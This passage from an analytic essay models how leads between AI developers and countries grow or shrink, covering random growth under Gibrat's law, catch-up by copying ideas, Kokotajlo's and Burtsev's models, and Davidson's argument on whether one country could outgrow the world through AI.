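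In a large field of N actors, the sum of squared shares is 1/N times the average squared size divided by the square of the average size. When the logarithm of size follows a bell curve with variance σ²t, that last quotient is e^(σ²t), so

effective number of competitors = N × e^(−σ²t)

If σ = 0.5, an ordinary good or bad year multiplies or divides an actor's size by about 1.65 relative to the trend. After four years, σ²t is 1 and the effective number of actors has fallen by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A field that began with 100 equal actors is then as concentrated as a field of 37 equal actors, and after eight years as a field of 14. By the fourth year, the median actor's share has dropped to 61% of the average, although its growth was typical.

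The formula applies only to a large number of actors, but chance can also separate two. If two actors start at the same level and receive shocks of this size, there is a 50% chance that one will be more than 2.6 times as large as the other after four years. The shocks are no more likely to help the actor that is already ahead, so if A starts at twice B's level, B has about a 30% chance of being ahead four years later.

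Luck of this size can also hide a real difference in growth rate for years. Suppose A quadruples in an average year and B triples, and both receive these shocks. B would be ahead after one year in about a third of cases, and after four years in about a fifth. The expected gap grows in proportion to time, while the spread due to luck grows only with the square root of time, so the difference in rate eventually outweighs luck. But it takes six years for the expected gap to equal one standard deviation of luck.

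### How catch-up limits the spread

Under Gibrat's law the spread grows forever, because nothing pulls an unlucky actor back towards the others. Suppose that each year every actor closes some fraction c of the gap between its own log size and the field's average, for example by copying what worked elsewhere. Old luck then fades while new luck keeps arriving, and the variance settles where the two balance:

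long-run variance = σ² ÷ (1 − (1 − c)²)

With σ still at 0.5, closing a tenth of the gap each year is enough to keep the effective number from falling by more than a factor of 3.7. The limit is 1.8 if actors close a quarter of the gap each year and 1.4 if they close half. Individual actors still rise and fall, but the field stops getting more concentrated. *Empirical Methods for Dynamic Power Law Distributions in the Social Sciences* (2016) reaches a similar result for more general kinds of random growth, where concentration depends on the variance of the shocks relative to the strength of the pull back towards the rest.

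Even weak catch-up therefore changes the long-run outcome completely, but the first few years much less. If actors close a tenth of the gap each year, the effective number still falls by a factor of about 2.1 in the first four years, compared with 2.7 without catch-up.

### Whether real firms fit Gibrat's law

In *Gibrat's Law*, Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik reviewed about 60 tests of the law and concluded that it is neither generally valid nor systematically wrong. It holds best among the largest firms and in some service industries. For example, growth rates were similar across size classes among the 500 largest American industrial corporations in the mid-1950s. More often, small firms grow faster than large ones. In one study of 100 American manufacturing industries, growth rates fell with firm size in 89% of them.

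Some of that apparent catch-up comes from counting only survivors, because small firms fail more often. When another study of American manufacturing included firms that failed, average growth did not differ significantly between size classes in 60% of 408 industries. Among nearly 2,000 British companies between 1948 and 1960, large firms grew faster than small ones in 19 of 21 industries, although the difference was statistically significant in only three.

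The assumption that shocks are equally large for everyone fits the evidence less well. *Growth volatility and size* (Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2018) used official business registers from many countries and found that growth volatility falls with firm size, with an average elasticity of −0.18. A firm ten times as large therefore has shocks about a third smaller. If σ fell from 0.5 to 0.33, four years of random shocks would reduce the effective number of competitors by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.7.

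Once a firm is large, though, further growth may add little stability. In *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025) studied French manufacturers from 2000 to 2019. Volatility fell steeply with size up to annual sales of about €350,000, with an elasticity of around −0.5, and then almost levelled off.

If a firm consisted of equal, independent parts, the elasticity of its growth volatility with respect to its size would be exactly −0.5, because the parts' good and bad years partly cancel. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) analyzes firms whose parts are very unequal. A few parts then make up much of the firm, however many parts it has, so good and bad years cancel far less. An AI developer that depends on one family of models is probably in this position, and its size would give it little protection if a generation of those models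 failed.

Firms' growth rates also don't follow a bell curve. Fontanelli and colleagues note that the distribution for whole sectors and countries is tent-shaped, with more extreme years. If yearly shocks had that shape and the same σ of 0.5, the effective number in a very large field would fall by a factor of 5.5 in four years, because a few developers with extraordinary years would account for much of the total.

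All of this evidence comes from ordinary industries, most of which grow by a few percent a year. It makes Gibrat's law a reasonable first guess for a handful of large competitors, but it can't supply a value of σ for AI developers.

### How long an advantage has to last

The time a faster actor needs to change the ratio by a given factor is

years needed = log(factor) ÷ (gA − gB)

If A grows fourfold a year and B grows threefold, the ratio of A to B doubles in 2.4 years and increases tenfold in 8. The record outside AI suggests that growth advantages don't usually last that long.

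Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared countries' growth in income per person from one decade to the next. The correlation between adjacent decades was only 0.24 to 0.36. A country can be expected to keep about 30% of its growth advantage in the following decade and 20% or less after that. If a country grows three percentage points faster than average for ten years, it gains about 35% on the rest. After twenty years it would be 82% ahead if it kept growing at that rate, but only about 48% ahead if its advantage faded as usual. Pritchett and Summers recall that Paul Samuelson's 1961 economics textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. In the late 1980s, many people expected Japan to keep outcompeting everyone else.

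Companies' advantages seem to fade as well. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, followed American listed firms from 1951 and found essentially no persistence in earnings growth, even among technology companies and firms that had grown quickly for years. Sales growth persisted somewhat. Only about 10% of firms grew by more than 18% a year for a decade. Chan and colleagues measured growth per share, which leaves out expansion paid for by issuing new shares, so their result is weaker evidence about the size of whole companies.

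AI companies' growth rates have changed within months. Early in 2026, Epoch AI compared how fast revenue had grown at the two leading companies since each had reached $1 billion a year. Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's around the middle of 2026. Epoch AI warned that such rates often fall as companies grow, and that Anthropic's had already slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about 14 months from January to catch up.

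Anthropic took at most seven months to overturn a revenue lead that OpenAI had built over several years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's rose from about $21 billion to a little over $40 billion. Part of Anthropic's lead comes from accounting, because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own cut. That difference may affect the date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI, but it can hardly explain why the ratio between their revenues changed almost fourfold in seven months.

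A lead gained this way is easy to lose because the ratio between A and B depends only on the sum of past differences in growth. If A has an edge for two years and B then has an equal edge for two years, the ratio returns to where it started, however much both have grown. If growth speeds up, the follower needs less time to catch up. A 10% edge for five years at tenfold yearly growth makes A 3.2 times as large as B. If growth then speeds up to around a hundredfold a year and the 10% edge passes to B, B catches up in two and a half years.

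## How copied ideas change the gap

A follower can read the leader's papers, study its products, hire its staff or steal its code, and then skip much of the work the leader had to do. Whether this closes the gap depends on how much of the leader's progress the follower can use and how quickly.

### Hoarded ideas and public ones

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used a simple model to answer objections like Christiano's, that one project is unlikely to out-research the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and makes them public or keeps them private. It can use every public idea plus its own private ones.

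Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, A has 100 private ones, and each of ten rivals has 60 private ones that nobody else has found. The rivals have 600 private ideas between them, but each can use only 1,060 ideas, while A can use 1,100. If A gains private ideas slightly faster than any single rival, its lead over each of them keeps growing, even though together they discover far more than A does. The rivals could overtake A by pooling their ideas, which would give them 1,600. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to build, because he believed AI progress depends mostly on rare, talented people talking face to face.

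Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. In his revised model, a project's progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards all its ideas, the clock-time lead stays fixed, as it does for any isolated developers that follow the same growth law. He compares them to two identical cars accelerating up a highway on-ramp, which stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows.

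He then supposes that the leader finds only 10% of its ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. In the car analogy, these discoveries are a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the first car's acceleration. The first car's lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks sharply in time.

To see how large the difference is, suppose A starts with 1,100 usable ideas and B with 1,000, A's total doubles every year, and each project finds private ideas in proportion to its total. The table compares their positions at the start and 3.3 years later, when A's total has grown tenfold.

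| Share of A's new ideas found in-house | A's lead in ideas | A's clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100, then 1,000 | 50 days throughout |
| 30% | 100, then 200 | 47 days, then 10 |
| 10% | 100, then 126 | 46 days, then 6 |

In the last row, A's lead in ideas has grown by about a quarter, but B is gaining ideas ten times as fast as before and needs six days to make up the difference. The capability ratio, measured in usable ideas, has fallen from 1.10 to 1.01.

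Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead through a period of rapid growth, almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. He still thought a company doing 30% of the relevant research might be able to dominate. He assumed throughout that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up.

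The public share of new ideas could also change. In the 2019 article, Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" once AI began to speed up innovation. In the revised model, complete secrecy would stop A's clock-time lead from shrinking but would not restore the time already lost. If A and B both went quiet at the end of the period in the last row, A would stay six days ahead.

### A follower that only copies

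Public ideas reach everyone at once in Kokotajlo's model, but real copying takes time. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) proposed two ways to describe this delay, to explain why education matters more when technology is changing. Better-educated American farmers, for example, tended to adopt new methods earlier.

In their first model, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the frontier does. They found this unsatisfactory, partly because a follower with more to gain from new techniques should adopt them faster. In their second model, the follower's speed is proportional to the gap. If A is the frontier and B is the follower,

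dB/dt = c(A − B)

If c is 1 per year and the frontier stands still, the follower closes 63% of the gap in the first year, 63% of what remains in the second, and so on. But the frontier is also moving, with a growth exponent of g. The follower's level as a share of the frontier, B ÷ A, then changes at the speed

c(1 − B/A) − g(B/A)

The first term is the ground the follower gains by copying, and the second is the ground it loses because the frontier moves. They cancel when

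B ÷ A = c ÷ (c + g)

Dividing the logarithm of the capability ratio by g, as before, gives the follower's clock-time lag:

lag = ln(1 + g/c) ÷ g

The table uses c = 1.

| Growth exponent g | Frontier's growth each year | Follower's share of the frontier | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 67% | 9.7 months |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 50% | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 33% | 6.6 months |
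| 5 | 148-fold | 17% | 4.3 months |

When the frontier speeds up from the first row to the last, the follower drops from 67% of the leader's level to 17%, while its lag shrinks from about 10 months to about 4. The race therefore looks closer when the lead is measured in months, even though the leader goes from 1.5 times the follower's level to 6 times. Most of this change happens quickly, and the ratio passes 5 within six months.

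In every row, the follower grows as fast as the leader once the ratio has settled, although it does no research of its own. Its starting point doesn't affect the final ratio. With g at 0.5, followers that start at 90% and 30% of the frontier both end up at 67%. Equal growth rates are therefore poor evidence that two developers are equally good at research. A pure copier could match the leader's growth for years, then abruptly stop growing if the leader found a way to keep its ideas secret.

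Most real followers do some research themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind, closes about a tenth of the gap each month by copying, and also makes progress of its own. Copying initially provides 81% of its progress. If the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because copying slows as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

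Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much copying would produce them. The 81% therefore follows from those assumptions and was not measured. It illustrates how a follower can look close behind while depending heavily on the leader.

### When copying can't keep a follower in the race

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied Nelson and Phelps's second model to countries and added the follower's own research. Let gA be the leader's growth exponent and gB the one the follower could manage alone. With copying, the follower's growth exponent becomes

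gB + c(A/B − 1)

and its share of the frontier settles at c ÷ (c + gA − gB). If both would grow equally fast on their own, this share is 100%, so the follower catches up completely. With c = 1, it closes half the remaining gap about every eight months. This assumes that the leader learns nothing from the follower, but it gives a clear answer for that case. If two developers are equally good at research and only the one behind can copy, an initial lead fades away.

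In this version, a follower can never fall behind indefinitely, because the benefit of copying rises without limit as the gap widens. At 10% of the frontier, copying adds 9c to the follower's growth exponent, and at 1% it adds 99c. Benhabib and Spiegel doubted that this is always realistic, since a country may lack the skills or equipment to use technology far ahead of its own. They compared it with a second version, called logistic diffusion, in which the follower's growth exponent is

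gB + c(1 − B/A)

Copying now adds at most c to the follower's own growth rate, gB, however far behind the follower is. If the leader's growth rate, gA, is larger than gB + c, the follower's share of the frontier tends to zero. If it is smaller, that share settles at 1 − (gA − gB)/c, and the follower then grows as fast as the leader.

The two versions differ most when research speeds up, even if it speeds up by the same factor for both developers. If c is 1 and B's own research is 80% as fast as A's, with growth exponents of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, then B settles at about 90% of A's level in either version. If AI then makes both developers' own research 12 times as fast and c stays the same, the exponents become 6 and 4.8. In the first version, B drops to 45% of A's level and stays there. In the second, the difference of 1.2 between the exponents exceeds the most that copying can add, so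 the ratio of A to B grows without limit, eventually by at least 22% a year.

Benhabib and Spiegel compared the versions using data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, with the United States as the leader. They measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, and assumed that schooling helps a country both innovate and copy. The logistic version fit the data better, although the estimate was imprecise. In their preferred model, a country's adults over 25 needed to average at least 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for it to grow faster than the United States. In other versions of the model, the threshold ranged from 1.29 to 2.75 years.

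In 1960, 27 countries were below the threshold of 1.78 years of schooling, and 22 of them fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. Benhabib and Spiegel say that 49 countries in the whole sample grew faster than the United States, but the growth rates they list give only 32. Of those 32, 27 were among the 56 other countries above the threshold, and 5 were among the 27 below it. Countries with very low schooling therefore mostly fell further behind, but only about half of those above the threshold gained on the United States.

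The threshold also comes from the same 35 years of growth it appears to predict, and Benhabib and Spiegel acknowledge that the comparison is not a formal test. Countries could also rise above the threshold. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger remained under that year's slightly higher one. In a later growth model by the economist Nancy Stokey, countries can also stagnate at a level that doesn't depend on the frontier, and policies that bring in technology speed catch-up much more than education subsidies do.

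Compute may be the closest equivalent of schooling for an AI developer. A follower that knows exactly how the leader trained its best model still can't train one like it without enough chips. If so, a shortage of compute would both slow a developer's own research and limit how much it can gain from copying.

### When ideas flow both ways

In these models, copying helps the follower and leaves the leader's growth unchanged. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows improvements to pass back and forth, which can change how fast the whole field advances.

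For a single actor, Burtsev defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic:

reproduction number = gain × share transmitted ÷ hardening

The gain from better AI and the hardening of research are the opposing effects introduced earlier. The share transmitted is the part of the gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. If the gain times the share transmitted, divided by the hardening, is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effects fade. In one of Burtsev's reference cases, the gain is 3, the share transmitted starts at a half and hardening starts at 2, so the result starts at 0.75. It rises slightly above 1 as AI takes over more of the development process, then drops as research gets harder.

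For several actors, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix. The diagonal entries are each actor's own reproduction number, and the other entries measure how strongly one actor's improvements feed into another's research. The largest eigenvalue, or spectral radius, is the factor by which improvements across the whole network eventually multiply each cycle. It can be above 1 even if every actor's own number is below 1.

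For example, suppose A and B each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each passes on 0.3 of any improvement to the other. If A makes an improvement of size 1, the next cycle brings an improvement of 0.8 at A and 0.3 at B. The cycle after that brings 0.73 at A and 0.48 at B. The total goes from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21 and keeps growing by 10% a cycle. Without copying, A's improvement would have faded by 20% a cycle. The difference between A and B halves every cycle. Since Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, the ratio between them moves back towards 1.

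Sharing can even turn a growing gap into a shrinking one. If A and B each had a reproduction number of 1.2 and shared nothing, a difference between them would grow by 20% each cycle. With the same transfers of 0.3, the difference would shrink by 10% each cycle, while their combined improvement would grow by 50%.

The extra speed depends on developers learning from each other. If B copied from A but A learned nothing from B, the largest eigenvalue in the first example would still be 0.8, and improvements would eventually fade across the network. A leader that everyone copies but that has nothing to learn from them loses part of its lead without progressing any faster.

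Burtsev simulates three cases with three actors each. In the first, closed laboratories have strong internal feedback and share little, and the leading one starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1. In the open ecosystem, every actor has a number below 1 on its own, but strong transfers connect them. In global competition, each bloc is also below 1 on its own, but transfers between the leading blocs raise the network's reproduction number to about 1.15. The last three columns give the years until the first actor reaches each of two capability thresholds, which Burtsev labels artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the time between them.

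| Case | Research effort | Feedback delay | AGI | ASI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

In the simulation, the open ecosystem reaches the second threshold first, despite having the lowest research effort and a longer feedback delay than the closed laboratories. Its advantage over them therefore has to come from the transfers. This supports Hanson's 2008 argument that a group loses useful insights when it isolates itself. The leading closed laboratory gradually pulls away from its rivals, but it reaches the second threshold about four years after the first actor in the open ecosystem.

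Burtsev points out that all the strategic parameters, including the strength of the transfers, are illustrative. The dates depend on a baseline in which the first threshold would take 24 years to reach without any feedback from AI, so only the comparisons between cases are informative. The dates are also for the first actor to cross each threshold, so they don't show how far behind the others are at that point.

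### Does copying speed up when discovery does?

In the Nelson–Phelps example, the frontier sped up tenfold while c stayed at 1. Holding c at 1 has a large effect on the result. Suppose a follower starts at 67% of the frontier and 9.7 months behind, and g then rises from 0.5 to 5.

| How copying responds | Follower's share of the frontier | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| It speeds up tenfold too (c = 10) | 67% | 1 month |
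| The rate of closing the gap stays the same (c = 1) | 17% | 4.3 months |
| The delay stays the same (9.7 months) | 1.7% | 9.7 months |

The third row is Nelson and Phelps's first model. In all three rows the follower ends up growing as fast as the leader, but the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower in the first row and 58 times as capable in the last.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that copying would not keep up with innovation. If AI made innovation 10 to 100 times as fast, he expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common, because they would still depend on people, companies, governments and much the same internet. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He was not very confident, since AI might make spying either easier or harder. A reader commenting on the 2021 correction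 similarly argued that leaking and spying rely largely on social means, which may not speed up with technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of clock-time leads.

Part of the copying process probably does speed up. An idea first has to get out, and then the follower has to make it work. The second step is research and engineering, so AI could speed it up about as much as the leader's own work. Suppose each step takes six months when g is 0.5, which puts the leader 1.6 times ahead. If g rises to 5 and only the second step becomes ten times as fast, the total delay falls from 12 months to 6.6, and the leader is then about 16 times ahead. As everything else gets faster, the time ideas take to get out limits the follower more.

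The slow step can get faster independently, though. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long 46 major new products were on the market in the United States before competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. American economic growth did not speed up nearly as much, so imitation must have become easier in other ways. This is only indirect evidence about how quickly followers close a gap in capability, because a competitor may enter with a worse product.

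For AI, the natural comparison is between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The choice of measure can determine whether the gap between them appears to close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two developers who benefit from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms, one with a fixed compute budget and one whose spending on compute grows exponentially. It proves that the gap in their scores shrinks to zero in the long run on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Two models that score 99% and 99.9% look almost equal, although one makes ten times as many errors. Converging test scores could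 therefore result from an easy test rather than from faster copying.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale without a fixed maximum. According to Epoch AI, frontier models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. If copying had sped up by the same factor, open models' lag in months should have fallen by nearly half, and the gap in points should have stayed the same.

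The available estimates don't allow a clean comparison of the two periods. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025, but more than half of that time came after the acceleration. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points. The frontier's average pace was about 12 points a year in the earlier period, so copying that kept up with a pace of 15 points a year would have reduced the lag to about 2.4 months, but the lag rose. The gap in points hardly changed, however, and the margin of error for 2026, from 7 to 11 points, includes the earlier figure.

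The lag in months also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once its score is no longer significantly lower than the earlier closed model's. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag would be six months. *How far behind are open models?* uses a different set of tests and finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. That finding also gives no sign of a steady decline. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer estimated lags for particular skills later in 2026, at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of visual reasoning, but it has no earlier figures for those skills.

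Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by between 4 and 14 months from 2023 to early 2026, so short-term variation could easily hide a change of a month or two in the lag. Followers' lags also depend on their own research and compute, so a longer lag doesn't necessarily mean slower copying. Some catch-up clearly happens with each release. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the categories where they trail the best rival, with a coefficient of 0.48. If followers closed a similar share of the gap with every release, more frequent releases would raise c even if followers copied no more per release than before.

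## Trade and whether one country could outgrow the rest

Trade ties countries' growth together even when they learn nothing from each other. Tom Davidson considered both trade and the spread of ideas between countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asked whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone, which he saw as one route to a decisive strategic advantage. He called his conclusions tentative and set military responses aside.

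At present, a large economy doesn't grow faster just because it is large. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do physical as well as cognitive work. A country could then use its output to build more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest. He argues that growth would become superexponential, although he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

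### How a small majority becomes almost everything

Davidson illustrates this with the hyperbolic formula Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k determines how fast it grows. Suppose k = 1 and two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 55% and 45% of world output.

| t | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
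| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 3.14 | 1.38 | 69% |
| 1.7 | 8.46 | 1.91 | 82% |
| 1.8 | 55 | 2.37 | 96% |

The larger bloc's output would become infinite at t = 1.82, so the formula has to fail before then. If the larger bloc initially grows 3% a year, one unit of time is about 18 years. Its share then rises by five percentage points in the first 18 years, but by 14 points in the less than two years between t = 1.7 and t = 1.8.

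Davidson estimates how fast growth would have to become for one country to outgrow the rest. If two countries both grow by 3% a year and one produces 50% more than the other, it is about 14 years ahead. It keeps that 14-year lead if both follow the same growth path in isolation. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival and more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks.

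The result changes once countries trade. Davidson argues that if they trade extensively, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If everyone else formed a bloc with the other 75%, the American share would fall to 10% by t = 1 and to about 1% by t = 1.3. If the others didn't trade with each other, the United States would outgrow them instead. Against five isolated economies with 15% each, its share would reach 85% at t = 3.9.

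### Getting past half of world output

A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else on its own. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States' share would rise from 25% to 73%. The same relative growth would take China from around 20% to 67%.

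The British comparison only weakly supports this, because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended far below half. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2019 that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few leading nations, but there were always several, and they kept each other in check.

A country could outgrow the rest more directly by automating first. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American data on what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, even without new technology. At that rate, output would quadruple in two years. If the United States quadrupled its output before anyone else began to automate, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 57%. This calculation is generous, since Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double for the first time.

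In Binder's estimate, however, an automated economy doubles every year regardless of its size. If the rest of the world automated two years after the United States, the American share of world output would stop rising at 57%. It would keep rising towards 100% only if an economy's growth rate increased with its size, as Davidson assumes.

A more conventional economic model gives a much smaller effect. *The Global Transition*, by Benzell and co-authors, projects that the United States will produce 14.4% of world output in 2100 without transformative AI and 25.3% with it, which is roughly its present share. China's share with transformative AI is 16.9%.

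A bloc of allied countries may already produce most of the world's output, without any gains from AI. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, which adds up to 50.5%. Adding other allies such as South Korea would raise the total, but the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. A majority this thin would take a long time to matter. Under the hyperbolic formula, a bloc that starts at 50.5% reaches 90% of world output only after its rivals have grown 45-fold. If it starts at 55%, it gets there after they have grown fivefold.

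### Whether trade can carry an actor past half

An older argument suggests that no actor can get far past half by trading. The LessWrong user ESRogs first made it in a comment on Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), in response to the view that small differences in growth rates would lead to gigantic differences in power in a fast-moving world. The comment also appears in *All of ESRogs's Comments + Replies*.

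ESRogs assumed that both sides of a trade gain equally in absolute terms. A small actor can then grow much faster than the rest of the world, because the same gain is a larger proportion of its output. If an actor starts with 10% of world output and all growth comes from trade between it and the rest of the world, it grows nine times as fast as the rest of the world at first.

| | Actor's output | Everyone else's output | Actor's share |
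|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After everyone else doubles | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| After they double again | 280 | 360 | 44% |
| After they double a third time | 640 | 720 | 47% |

The actor grows tenfold in the first period but only 2.3-fold in the third, when everyone else doubles. Its share approaches 50% but never passes it. ESRogs argued that refusing to trade would be worse, because competitors that did trade would grow faster.

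ESRogs gave two examples. The Asian Tigers grew faster than the world economy until their income per person approached that of other developed countries. Tesla's revenue had grown by about 50% a year for ten years, and ESRogs expected it to grow at close to that rate for another five to ten years, until the size of the car market became a limit. ESRogs later acknowledged that Tesla had missed 50% growth in 2023 despite cutting prices.

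The limit of one half depends entirely on the equal split. Davidson considers a different bargain, in which each country gains in proportion to its size, so shares of world output never change. He calls this natural and fair-seeming, and notes that trade hasn't given the United States a majority of world output over the past hundred years. A country with a quarter of world output can't easily demand more, because its share would shrink towards irrelevance if the others traded without it. A country with more than half is in a stronger position because it can outgrow the others without any deal. A monopoly on advanced AI could also give a smaller actor most of the gains, since its trading partners couldn't get the technology elsewhere.

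### The cost of breaking supply chains

Even a country with more than half of world output depends on others for essential goods. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build such machines itself.

Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States produced more than half of world output before the break, it would still do so afterwards. The loss might also be brief, because an economy needs about 1.6 doublings to recover from a threefold drop, which takes 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. A government might accept that loss for lasting dominance, and its ability to withstand it might be enough to secure a favourable trade deal. Davidson finds it especially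 plausible that a leader would withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

This reply works only if the break reduces both sides' output by about the same proportion. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%. If American output falls to a third of its former level and everyone else's falls to a half, each side ends up with 20% of the original world total, and the American lead is gone. A trading bloc that kept ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might well suffer less than a country that lost both.

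### Stopping the technology from spreading

Davidson takes copying more seriously than the other objections. A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would have to slow the copying down, and he thinks this could be extremely hard. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance improved with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. If a developer sells access to its models, customers can train their own models on the outputs, and a country that exports robots can't stop buyers from taking them apart.

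Trade makes the problem worse because AI is most valuable when combined with things that other countries own. If the United States has abundant AI workers, they can earn the most by directing people and machines wherever the factories already are. American AI might tell German workers how to use German factories to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany and would probably build the next generation there. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

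American companies would compete to make such sales. Each sale would raise American output, but it would also help the buyer's country learn to make the technology itself, which would reduce the American share of future output. The seller has no reason to consider that effect, so the government would have to block many profitable sales to prevent it. Davidson doubts that a country would choose to make its democratic partners, and itself, poorer for the sake of dominance.

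Current American policy both promotes and restricts AI exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will separate leading economies from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did, and describes a policy of establishing dominance through technology exports. These are largely the sales that Davidson thinks a country would have to prevent to outgrow the rest. The United States also restricts exports of AI chips, and according to Binder it temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

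Copying doesn't help every country equally. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology, but Mali fell further behind. According to ChatGDP, a blog on economic growth, Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. In the blog's model of an AI boom, poorer countries automate ten years later than rich ones, and their average income after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Copying could keep Germany close to the leader while much of the world fell far behind.

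### Splits within the winning bloc

Outgrowing the world might also set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives several reasons why they might join anyway. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other reasons more convincing. First, members might share an ideology, such as democracy, that excludes their rivals but doesn't divide the members themselves. Second, if a single country outgrows the world, its government can stop part of the country from breaking away.

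The last reason does not help an alliance, and the United States produces about half of the output of the Western bloc described above. If that bloc outgrew everyone else and the American share within it rose slightly, the United States could then outgrow its allies. The allies would have good reason to demand guarantees before helping. Even a single country might not stay united. A commenter on the Forethought article asked why the owners of most AI wealth would keep supporting the rest of the population, and how a government could make them do so if the rest had become relatively poor.

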